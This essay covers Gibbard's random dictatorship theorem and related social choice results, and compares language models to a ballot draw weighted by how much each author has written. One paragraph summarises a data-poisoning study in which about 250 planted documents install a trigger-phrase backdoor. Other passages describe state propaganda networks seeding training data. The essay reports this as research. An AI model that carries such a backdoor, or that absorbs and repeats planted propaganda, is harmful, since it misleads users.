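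Later work has shown that the theorem still holds when ex post efficiency is weakened to unanimity, which requires only that an alternative win for certain if everyone ranks it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) starts from this version and extends it to rules whose outcome may be a set of alternatives instead of a single one.

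A strategy-proof scheme that allows a little inefficiency must still be mostly a random dictatorship. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) quantified this in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. With m alternatives, if a strategy-proof scheme never gives an alternative that everyone ranks below another a probability of more than (1 − ε)/m, then a random dictatorship makes up at least a share ε of the scheme. With four alternatives, a limit of 5% gives ε = 0.8, so at least four fifths of the scheme is a random dictatorship. The required share reaches zero only when the limit is 25%, the probability each alternative would have if the group ignored the ballots and chose uniformly at random.

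### An option that every outlook prefers to the lottery

Ex post efficiency rules out an alternative only if some other single alternative is better for everyone. In the prognosis example it rules out nothing, because each of T, W and F is someone's first choice. But a lottery over those three can still be worse for everyone than S.

| Outlook | Expected value of the ballot draw | Value of S for certain |
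|---|---|---|
| Truth-first | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Comfort-first | 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Family-first | 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.355 | 0.6 |

All three would rather have the doctor ask the woman how much she wants to know (S) than leave the choice to the draw. Showing this doesn't require comparing one person's values with another's, since each row compares two numbers on one person's scale. Yet the draw never selects S, because S is nobody's first choice.

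A scheme is ex ante efficient if it never gives a lottery when some other lottery, or a sure alternative, has higher expected value for everyone. Random dictatorship fails this test. Gibbard's second corollary is that, with at least three alternatives, any scheme that is both strategy-proof and ex ante efficient is an outright dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

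The ballots contain only rankings, so the three outlooks would submit the same ballots whether each valued S at 0.99 or at 0.01. If they value S at 0.99 and think little of their third choices, S is better for everyone than any lottery that spreads its probability over two or more of T, W and F, unless one of these is nearly certain. Raising the value of S closer to 1 removes that exception. If they value S at 0.01, everyone would gain if the scheme divided any probability on S equally among T, W and F. A scheme that uses only the rankings, and must be efficient however much the outlooks value S, therefore has to choose T, W or F with certainty. Each of these is efficient because it gives one outlook the best result it can get.

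The argument so far covers one profile, and Gibbard's own proof makes it general. Suppose a scheme is a mixture of dictatorships in which one voter's share is α, strictly between 0 and 1. This voter wants x, everyone else wants z, and there is a compromise y. If each voter values their favorite at 1 and the other side's favorite at 0, the lottery is worth α to the first voter and 1 − α to each of the others. If the first voter values y a little above α, and the others value it a little above 1 − α, they all prefer getting y for certain to the lottery.

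The gap can be much larger than in the prognosis example. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, imagine 1,000 people choosing among 1,001 alternatives. Each person has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice. A random dictatorship gives that second choice probability 0. If the draw is uniform, each person gets their favourite one time in a thousand and otherwise gets an alternative they like less than the shared second choice.

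How serious this flaw is depends on what we know about people's preferences. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, use a weaker test, under which a lottery fails only if some other lottery is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, on every utility scale that fits the rankings. Random dictatorship passes this test when no one's ranking has ties. The rankings alone don't show whether a truth-first voter prefers S to a 0.40 chance of T. We can call the lottery wasteful only if we also know how strongly people hold their preferences, which the ballots don't record.

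### Letting people report how much they care

One remedy is to collect the voters' values as well as their rankings. Suppose a scheme asks the three voters for their values and starts with probability shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If a voter reports valuing S at 0.5 or more, that voter's share goes to S. Otherwise it goes to the voter's first choice. If all three report honestly, all the shares go to S, and everyone is better off than under the ballot draw.

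Now suppose the truth-first voter reports valuing S at 0.4. The result is a 0.40 chance of T and a 0.60 chance of S, which is worth 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.88 to this voter, compared with 0.8 from reporting honestly. The same lie raises the comfort-first voter's expected value from 0.7 to 0.805, and the family-first voter's from 0.6 to 0.70. Each gains because their own share of the probability stays on their favorite option while the others' shares go to S. If all three lie this way, the result is the original lottery, worth 0.45, 0.45 and 0.355 to them respectively.

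Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that this problem extends beyond one scheme. Any strategy-proof and unanimous scheme is a random dictatorship, even if it lets voters report numerical values for the options. Only their first choices can affect the outcome.

Hylland's theorem is harder to prove than Gibbard's because changing one reported value could affect the probability of every alternative, while a switch on a ranked ballot affects only two. Dutta and colleagues published a simpler proof in 2007. In an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) conceded that one step fails because they had exchanged the order of two limits without justification. They could repair it only by adding an assumption, such as that an alternative everyone ranks last gets probability 0. Hylland's theorem does not rest on their proof. Nandeibam (2013),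 in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, proved a related result that also lets people value two alternatives equally. In that setting, a unanimous and strategy-proof scheme gives each person some chance of being a "weak dictator", whose favourites always include the winner.

The theorem requires that people can distinguish arbitrarily small differences in value. In the 2007 paper, Dutta and colleagues also constructed a scheme that is an exception to it when people can't distinguish values closer together than some fixed gap. The exception is small, because as the gap shrinks to zero, any convergent sequence of such schemes converges to a random dictatorship.

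Lederer tried a different relaxation, which requires safety from manipulation only for voters with certain kinds of utility scale. One of his schemes adopts an alternative outright when all but one voter put it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. It is strategy-proof for voters whose utility gap between first and second choice is at least as large as the gap between second and last. The truth-first voter doesn't qualify, since the first gap is only 0.2 and the second is 0.8. If this voter's second choice were one vote short of winning outright, the voter could gain by putting it first and avoiding the lottery. Lederer concludes that schemes can be both strategy-proof and decisive only if voters strongly prefer their favourites. The prognosis example is difficult because its voters lack such strong preferences and are all fairly content with the same second choice.

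The theorem also assumes that any profile of rankings is possible. In *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) found more attractive strategy-proof schemes for the profiles in which one alternative beats every other in a majority vote, as S does here. They also found that, for an odd number of voters, this set of profiles can hardly be enlarged without returning to random dictatorships.

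### When people are indifferent

Gibbard's voters can't express ties, but real people often have them. A comfort-first person might think W and F equally good, because either would spare the woman a blunt announcement. That person's ballot would have two first choices, and if it were drawn, the rule as stated wouldn't settle which to adopt.

If the drawn voter has two equal favourites, F and W, tossing a coin between them can be inefficient. When everybody else prefers F, the coin still picks W half the time, though F would have been better for the others and no worse for the drawn voter. The standard fix is random serial dictatorship, which puts all the voters in a random order. The first voter narrows the alternatives to their favourites, the next narrows those to their own favourites, and so on. This rule is ex post efficient, and no voter can gain by lying about their preferences.

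It can still give a lottery that everyone would exchange for another. Brandl and colleagues use four people and four alternatives, a, b, c and d, with braces marking ties:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c}, b, d |
| 2 | {b, d}, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b probability 5/12 each, and c and d 1/12 each. A fair coin toss between a and b is better for all four people, however strong their preferences are. Person 1, for instance, gets one of their top two choices half the time under either lottery, but the coin toss removes the 1/12 chance of d, which person 1 ranks last.

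Their theorem shows that, with at least four people and four alternatives, no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties can simultaneously treat all people and all alternatives alike, avoid such wasteful lotteries, and prevent manipulation. This holds even if a lie counts as manipulation only when the liar would gain on every utility scale that fits their ranking, which makes preventing manipulation a much weaker requirement than Gibbard's. Brandt reports a stronger theorem, found with a computer's help and checked by a proof assistant, that no rule has all these properties, whether or not it extends random dictatorship.

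Gibbard had already noticed that ties complicate his theorem. In a serial dictatorship with a fixed order, a "prime henchman" chooses among the options the dictator ranks equal top. Nobody can gain by lying, but the scheme isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes, because the outcome sometimes depends on the henchman's ballot as well as the dictator's. He did not think this weakened the result much. Whenever nobody reports a tie, any strategy-proof scheme coincides with such a mixture, so the scheme still settles a large class of cases in a way he considered unacceptable.

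### Two readings of the same theorem

Gibbard wrote that the force of his theorem lies in the view that any mixture of the kind he had characterised is "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". On this reading, the theorem shows that a group can be safe from strategic lying only if it uses a poor method of deciding, either ignoring all but one ballot or discarding all but two of the options.

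Brandt, surveying the field forty years later, called the result "much more positive" than the 1973 theorem. A strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance must have a fixed dictator if three or more outcomes are possible. A random dictatorship can give every voter the same probability of deciding, while remaining strategy-proof and never picking an option that everyone ranks below another. He notes that economists use rules of this kind to assign objects to people. He also thinks that Gibbard's test may be too strict, because a scheme can fail it by being manipulable on some contrived and highly unlikely utility scale. A weaker test might admit rules that leave less to chance.

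Gibbard judges the lottery against what one would want from a community's decision, while Brandt judges it against a permanent dictator. In Brandt's favourable example, people take turns choosing rooms or school places. Each person mostly decides about their own, and those who come later can still choose from what is left. In the prognosis case, the woman's doctor can follow only one recommendation, and the most probable result of the draw is T, which the comfort-first and family-first outlooks both rank last.

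Giving up S lets the group prevent lies. This makes sense for a committee whose members would otherwise misstate their views, but the benefit is less clear when the "voters" are people who wrote memoirs and forum posts with no ballot in mind.

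## Where a language model matches a random dictatorship and where it does not

If memoirs and forum posts take the place of ballots, each part of Gibbard's scheme should have a counterpart in the model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats every possible response to a prompt as an alternative. A model trained on people's preferences turns those preferences into a probability for each alternative, which is nearly Gibbard's definition of a decision scheme. An appendix compares a model that has only been pre-trained to an implicit random dictatorship in which each voter's weight is the volume of text they wrote.

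| Random dictatorship | Language model | In the prognosis example |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Author | A truth-first writer |
| Ballot | The author's text in the training data | An essay on telling patients the truth |
| Fixed probability of drawing the voter | The author's weight in the mixture | 0.40 for all truth-first writers together |
| First choice on the drawn ballot | The generated answer | T, tell her everything |

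### Whose text counts, and for how much

Gibbard's theorem allows unequal weights, so they alone do not stop a language model from matching a random dictatorship. But the model's weights reflect how much text each outlook has, not how many people hold it. Suppose two outlooks have equally many followers, but the followers of one write four times as much. A draw among people would be 50 to 50, while a draw among texts would be 80 to 20. A person's own view, such as a dying patient's, counts only if somebody wrote it down.

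Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data*, compared language models' answers with both public opinion and training data. They sampled 30 answers from each of eight models on each of 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and recorded how often the answers supported the Court. For public opinion, they used a survey with at least 1,500 respondents per case. For training data, they searched five public text collections for documents on each case and had Llama-3-70B, one of the eight models, score how far each document supported the decision.

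Only two of the eight models are known to have trained on one of these exact collections, and their answers correlated with it at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the eight showed no significant correlation with the public's answers. This is what one would expect if models weight outlooks by how much text expresses them rather than by how many people hold them, but 32 cases is a small sample, and all eight models had further training as assistants. For Llama-3-70B, the correlation with its training data (0.53) was too close to its correlation with Democratic respondents (0.48) for the test to separate them.

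Developers also discard much of what people write before training begins, so whoever filters the data helps set the weight each outlook gets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, explains why its developers filtered Russian-language text with special care. Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state on certain topics, so the Russian-language web tends to carry a single position on them, whether or not Russians agree with it. Keeping such text gives the state's position a large weight, while removing it leaves the topic to whoever else has written about it. Xu and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compares engineers choosing sources to the religious authorities who decided which texts belonged in scripture.

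A single institution can account for a surprising share of the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training collection for documents sharing long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

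Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were presumably copies and borrowings on other sites, and in the mixture formula each one adds to the weight of the original author. Waight and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone intending to influence models, and that the same argument applies to companies, interest groups and religious denominations. A church that has put decades of sermons online has more weight on questions about dying than a church of the same size with none online.

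### The person asking also sets the odds

Gibbard's weights stay the same whatever the voters submit, whereas a mixture's weights depend on the prompt. Suppose the two outlooks start at 80 to 20, and followers of the quieter one are five times as likely to write the words of a certain prompt. The updated weights are then in the ratio 0.80 × 1 to 0.20 × 5, or about 44 to 56. The prompt alone has put the quieter outlook ahead, with no change in anyone's views or in how much they have written.

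In the prognosis example, a question about a patient's rights would probably favour truth-first authors, and a question from a son about sparing his mother would favour the other two outlooks. The language of the question also matters. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, working blind, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models described a government more favourably in its country's own language where the press was less free. The Chinese answers moved in the expected direction, since a prompt in Chinese should shift weight towards people who write in Chinese, but these models were assistants, so later training may have contributed.

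One could restore the match by treating each prompt as a separate election with its own weights. For a given prompt, everything that determines the draw is settled before the answer begins, as in Gibbard's scheme. But the person who writes the prompt then chooses which election to hold, and nobody has that power in Gibbard's setting.

Another difference is that a language model's voters influence their own weights, whereas a ballot in Gibbard's scheme can't change the odds of its own selection. An author's weight after a prompt t is proportional to wₐ · p(t | a), so it is high for people who often write things like t. On the prognosis question, people who often argue about deathbed honesty therefore count for much more than people who think the answer too obvious to discuss.

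### Texts compared with ballots

Gibbard's voters may lie, but each voter at least uses a ballot to claim a preference. Many texts don't express their writers' own views. A journalist may quote a surgeon who hides bad news, a textbook writer may set out several views without choosing one, and a novelist may give the best lines to a character she despises. The central government ordered commercial newspapers as well as party ones to run the scripted articles that Waight and colleagues traced, so the articles reveal little about the outlooks of those papers' journalists.

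Strategy-proofness removes only the reason to lie that the voting rule creates. Writers still have many other reasons to lie, such as fear of the law or a wish to please their readers.

In another respect, ordinary writing is closer to the ballot draw than a full ballot would be. The draw uses only the top choice on the selected ballot, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that people usually put only their top choice into words. The paper describes people as something like language models, learning what to do from what those around them say. In its example, a person belongs to four communities, as a communist, a Christian, a cowboy and a computational biologist. Two of these communities rank three actions a₁, a₂, a₃, and the other two rank them a₃, a₂, a₁. Members of each community recommend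 only their favourite, so the person hears a₁ and a₃ and never learns that a₂ is everyone's second choice.

S is in the same position as a₂. If Leibo and colleagues are right, S can disappear before any draw, because people who would settle for asking the woman how much she wants to know don't write essays in favour of it. This probably overstates the problem for longer texts, because a memoir or a sermon, unlike a ballot, has room for concessions and second thoughts.

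Another difference, as those concessions show, is that an author could write many different texts, while a voter has a single first choice. Suppose every author in the prognosis example recommends their first choice four times in five and their second choice otherwise. The probabilities become 0.32 for T, 0.28 for W, 0.20 for F and 0.20 for S.

| Outlook | Expected value if authors always give their first choice | Expected value if they give their second choice one time in five |
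|---|---|---|
| Truth-first | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Comfort-first | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Family-first | 0.355 | 0.404 |

All three outlooks do better, but the rule is no longer a random dictatorship in Gibbard's sense, which requires a dictator's second choice to have probability 0. It is a mixture of unilateral schemes, and it is still strategy-proof, since no one can do better than ranking their true favourite first and true second choice second. However, it is no longer ex post efficient, because if everyone ranked T first and S second, the rule would still pick S a fifth of the time.

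Finally, the outlook a language model samples may not belong to any one author. An exact mixture never blends two authors within a text, but a network stores what it learns from all of them in the same set of numbers. Leibo and colleagues say that the human version of their network may select one influence for a situation or mix several into behaviour that none of them suggested. An experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that some mixing happens in real models. After extra training on Chinese state media, a model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government in other languages too, especially those with similar writing systems. In an exact mixture, the added authors would affect the answer to a prompt in another language only as far as they might have written that prompt themselves.

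A blended author might recommend S when no real author would. It might also combine comfort-first reasoning with a truth-first conclusion, producing advice that no actual person would defend. In Gibbard's scheme, by contrast, the drawn ballot always belongs to a member of the group.

### Writing more instead of lying

If the weights are fixed, a truth-first writer who hopes to influence future models can do no better than recommend T. But the writer can gain by publishing more, which increases the weight of truth-first views. If truth-first writers double their output and nobody else does, their weight rises from 0.40 to 0.80/1.40 = 0.57, and the lottery's expected value for them rises from 0.45 to 0.61. For comfort-first people, it falls from 0.45 to 0.32. If the other two groups then double their output too, the weights return to their original values, even though every group has written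 twice as much.

Social choice theorists know this weakness from elections in which organisers can't easily check who is voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting several votes under different identities. The ballot draw is not false-name-proof, because someone with four ballots in the hat is four times as likely to be drawn as someone with one. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer identified the false-name-proof rules that treat all alternatives alike and never reward a voter for abstaining. Such a rule picks an alternative at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two alternatives and adopts the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree.

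In the prognosis example, at least one outlook dissents on each of the six pairs, so these rules always end in a random pick or a coin toss, and each alternative gets exactly 25%. Only unanimity could change these probabilities. Publishing more text has no effect, and neither does the number of followers an outlook has.

People publish in order to influence models. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the monitoring company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda, with about 150 websites, had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Most of them repackaged material from Russian state media and officials. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. Other researchers who questioned four chatbots found this kind of disinformation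 in only 5% of answers, so the choice of questions seems to matter a lot. Chatbots also search the web as they answer, so neither figure shows how much of the disinformation came from their training data.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by researchers at the Atlantic Council, examined training data directly. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as a source of text, held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, and most of the 40,000 are too recent to have reached the base model that DFRLab tested, Llama 3.1 405B. However, the model could complete, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which the archive had captured at least 17 times.

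DFRLab also tried a site from another Russian operation, with nearly 10,000 archived pages, and got nothing back. An archived page can influence a model only if it passes the developer's filters, and DFRLab concludes that success depends partly on luck. Its prediction that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models remains untested.

An experiment by Waight and colleagues provides better evidence that added text can shift a model's opinions. They gave Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), extra training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, it answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news about the same events or on general Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable,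 but to a lesser extent. The model had seen little Chinese before, so a few thousand articles made up a larger share of its Chinese text than they would for most current models.

A behavior's share of the training text may not always determine whether a model learns it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted harmful documents in training data to teach models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

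The updating rule explains much of why a fixed number of documents can be enough, even though the weights in the formula are shares. Ordinary authors never use the phrase, so once it appears in a prompt, nearly all the weight goes to whoever wrote the planted documents, however small their share was at the start. Training only has to include enough examples for the network to learn the connection, and that number was roughly constant. The prognosis question is different, because thousands of people have written on it in ordinary words, and 250 more essays would have to compete with theirs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a few documents can change a model's opinions. In a related experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

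### How much one draw decides

Gibbard's community makes one decision, so it needs only one draw. A language model answers millions of questions, so to complete the comparison we need to know how many of them a single draw settles.

For a base model, a draw covers roughly one person's stretch of writing. An essay has one author throughout, but a model continuing a forum thread can draw a new author for each post. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies remain in the text and keep the weight on authors who might have written them, so the draw should extend to the later replies. A new conversation starts from the original weights on authors.

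Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply random dictatorship to the largest possible unit, the whole model. The developer draws one person, and the deployed model decides every question as that person would wish. They prove that this method is strategy-proof and respects unanimity. They also prove that a single model that randomizes its answers can match the expected effect on everyone of the lottery over whole models, either exactly or as closely as one likes. Their proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answers and adds up across all the questions the model will face.

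On that assumption, the size of the unit does not affect anyone's expected utility. Suppose there are 100 patients in the woman's situation. With a fresh draw for each, about 40 hear everything, 35 hear nothing and 25 depend on their families. With one draw for all of them, there is a 40% chance that all 100 hear everything, a 35% chance that all hear nothing and a 25% chance that all depend on their families. The expected number who hear everything is 40 in both cases.

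People may reasonably care about more than the expected number. Someone who puts truth first and dreads a world in which every doctor conceals the prognosis will prefer separate draws. Someone who thinks similar patients should receive similar treatment will prefer a single draw, even though they might lose it. The assumption that utilities add up leaves out both concerns.

Small units also let users avoid the result. Gibbard's voters have to accept the first ballot drawn, but someone using a chatbot can ask again. In three separate samples, T has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up at least once, and F, the least likely of the three answers, has a 58% chance. A son who regenerates the answer until he gets the advice to keep quiet has made the decision himself.

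### Which of Gibbard's conclusions carry over

Gibbard's findings about efficiency carry over best, because they depend only on the lottery and not on authors' motives. If, for a fixed prompt, a model matches its mixture exactly and authors recommend only their first choices, the model is ex post efficient but never recommends S. Filtering the data differently or publishing more essays can't change this, because no author ranks S first, so S has probability 0 under any set of weights. S gets a chance only to the extent that the match with a random dictatorship fails, either because authors sometimes recommend their second choice or because of blending.

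Strategy-proofness carries over in a much narrower form. If the amount an author writes and its effect on the weights are fixed, the author gains nothing by recommending something other than their favourite. But real authors can write more, and they can gain by misrepresenting their outlook in ways that raise their weight on particular prompts. A truth-first writer might open an essay as a family-first writer would and then argue for T, which would make T more likely when a family-first son asks the question.

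Gibbard's theorem still holds for any rule that works from rankings, but it is a weak reason for accepting the lottery in a language model. Anyone trying to influence a model can do so by producing a lot of text, and the lottery offers no protection against that.

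## Other rules for combining the same outlooks

If protection against lying voters matters little in a language model, rules that voters can manipulate are worth considering. The table gives the figures that four of these rules use in the prognosis example.

| Alternative | Weight of first choices | Borda score | Majority contests won | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: tell her everything | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
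| W: withhold it | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.425 |
| F: let the family decide | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.47 |
| S: ask her how much she wants to know | 0 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.715 |

The options rank T, W, F, S by first choices and in the reverse order on the other three measures. The ballot draw therefore most often picks the option that does worst on those three.

### First choices, points and majorities

Plurality picks the option with the most first choices, which here is T. It uses the same information as the ballot draw but picks T with certainty instead of 40% of the time, so the two outlooks that rank T last would prefer the draw.

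Plurality also depends on what counts as one option. Suppose half the truth-first people want the doctor to tell the woman in person, and the other half want a chaplain in the room. Each version of T then has 0.20, and W wins with 0.35. The ballot draw would still give the two versions a combined probability of 0.40 and leave the probabilities of W and F unchanged. Brandt calls this property cloning-consistency, which means that adding variants of one alternative must not change the probability of another. It matters for a language model because its alternatives are texts, and no two are quite alike, so somebody would have to sort them into options before applying plurality.

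Borda's rule uses whole rankings. With four alternatives, each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. S gets two points from every ballot and wins with an average of 2.0. F is next with 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

Removing a losing option can change the winner under Borda's rule. In one of Brandt's examples, three voters rank the alternatives a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Borda's rule gives b seven points and a six, so b wins, although three of the five voters prefer a to b. Without c, which every voter ranks below b, a would win by three points to two. The rule also gives voters a reason to lie about their rankings. If two of the three who want a put b last, b drops to five points and a wins. No single outlook could gain this way in the prognosis example, because T, W and F would each still lose if its supporters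 ranked S last.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. S is one, since it beats T by 0.60 to 0.40, W by 0.65 to 0.35 and F by 0.75 to 0.25. T, which plurality picks, loses to each of the other three.

Borda's rule and majority contests both require everyone's second and third choices, which people don't record when they write only in praise of their favourites.

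### When every option loses to another

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner because the majority preferences form a cycle. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, extend the idea to such profiles. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) describe them through a game in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Two players each name an alternative, and the player whose alternative a randomly drawn voter prefers wins. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is to name it, so in the prognosis example the maximal lottery selects S with certainty. Otherwise the best strategy is to name alternatives at random, and the probabilities it assigns to them are the maximal lottery.

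Brandt gives an example with five voters. Two rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Three of the five prefer *a* to *b*, four prefer *b* to *c*, and three prefer *c* to *a*. The maximal lottery picks *a* with probability 3/5 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/5 each. When the majority preferences among three alternatives form a cycle, as they do here, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin between *b* and *c* is three votes and the other two margins are one vote each, so *a* is three times as likely as *b* or *c*. The ballot draw picks *a* and *b* with probability 2/5 each and *c* with probability 1/5, and Borda's rule picks *b*.

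When a maximal lottery is compared with any single alternative, on average at least as many voters prefer the lottery's result as prefer the alternative. The ballot draw doesn't guarantee this. In the five-voter example, it loses to alternative a by an average of a fifth of a vote, and in the prognosis example it loses heavily to S.

Maximal lotteries give up strategy-proofness in return. Suppose comfort-first people valued S at 0.6 instead of the example's 0.7, and submitted the false ranking W, T, S, F. T would then beat S, S would beat W, and W would beat T. The maximal lottery would pick W with probability 0.5, T with 0.3 and S with 0.2, which is worth 0.62 to them. Their true ranking would get them S, worth only 0.6. If they valued S at 0.7, the false ranking would get them 0.64 instead of 0.7.

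With only two alternatives, Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both reduce to majority rule, which is strategy-proof. In Brandt's example of how the ballot draw can do worse, two people prefer a and one prefers b. Majority rule picks a and satisfies two thirds of the group. The ballot draw picks a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, so it satisfies 5/9 of the group on average. The gap widens if people dislike risk. Brandt adds that the draw avoids the "tyranny of the majority", since the person who prefers b has a chance of getting it.

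### Adding up values

Rankings leave out how strongly people hold their preferences. To include that strength, we can multiply each outlook's values by its weight and add the results. For S this gives 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.715. The ballot draw scores 0.426, less than F alone. A lottery's total is the average of its outcomes' totals, so by this measure a lottery can never beat choosing the best option.

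The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states precisely. It concerns a fixed group of people and the lotteries over some set of outcomes, and it has three conditions:

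- Each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility on some scale.
- The overall ranking, from better to worse for the group, obeys the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the overall ranking does too.

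The theorem is that the overall ranking must then order lotteries by the sum of everyone's expected utilities, each on a suitable scale. The ballot draw violates the last condition because every outlook prefers S to it.

The difficulty is choosing a "suitable scale". The truth-first value of 0.8 for S means that a truth-first person would be indifferent between S for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of T and a 20% chance of W. Such gambles fix the numbers within one person's scale. But multiplying all of that person's values by ten would leave every choice between gambles unchanged and would give the person ten times the influence on the sum.

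So the theorem alone does not determine that S wins. F would have the highest total if family-first values were multiplied by more than 3.45, W if comfort-first values were multiplied by more than 3.76, and T if truth-first values were multiplied by more than 4.94. These factors are large, so S is a fairly safe answer here. In closer cases, the answer would depend on the choice of scales.

Harsanyi (2008), in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that we cannot add people's utilities unless they are in the same units, but he thinks we compare them all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will consider which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi thinks such comparisons are meaningful even though we make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He admits, however, that a person who sees nothing in an esoteric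 form of abstract art may have no way to tell how much its admirers enjoy it. Comparing moral outlooks may be more like this case than the concert ticket case, because someone who feels no pull towards leaving the decision to the family is badly placed to judge how much a family-first person would mind losing.

Greaves also reports an objection to the theorem's conditions from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. Comfort-first people may want the doctor to keep quiet because they think bad news hastens death. If they are wrong, their high value for W comes partly from a medical error, but a sum would still count it in full.

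Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well a person's life goes, so their sum may not be the total well-being that utilitarians had in mind. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. Either way, adding utilities requires knowing the strength of each preference in units comparable between people, and voters in a ballot draw don't report strength at all.

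### How much welfare the draw can lose

Computer scientists have studied how badly a rule can do when it uses only people's rankings of the alternatives, not how bad each alternative is for them. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) represents voters and alternatives as points in a space. The distance between a voter and an alternative measures how bad that alternative is for the voter, so voters rank nearer alternatives higher. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the expected total distance from voters to its result and the total distance from voters to the best alternative.

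They prove that the distortion of random dictatorship with n equally weighted voters is at most 3 − 2/n, and that an example reaches this limit. Suppose X and Y are two units apart, 99 people stand at X, and one stands just past the midpoint toward Y. The group's total distance is about 1 unit from X and 199 from Y. The draw picks Y one time in a hundred, so the expected total distance is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98.

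No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) gives the standard illustration. Two voters disagree about a and b, and the rule picks b. The voter who prefers a may be located exactly at a, while the other is at the midpoint and nearly indifferent. The voters' total distance to b is then three times their total distance to a. A coin toss gives an expected total of only twice the minimum, whichever voter is the nearly indifferent one. Plurality has no finite limit, according to Anshelevich and Postl, and Cai and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner's total distance can be up to three times the minimum. In this setting, drawing a ballot is therefore about as safe as picking the Condorcet winner.

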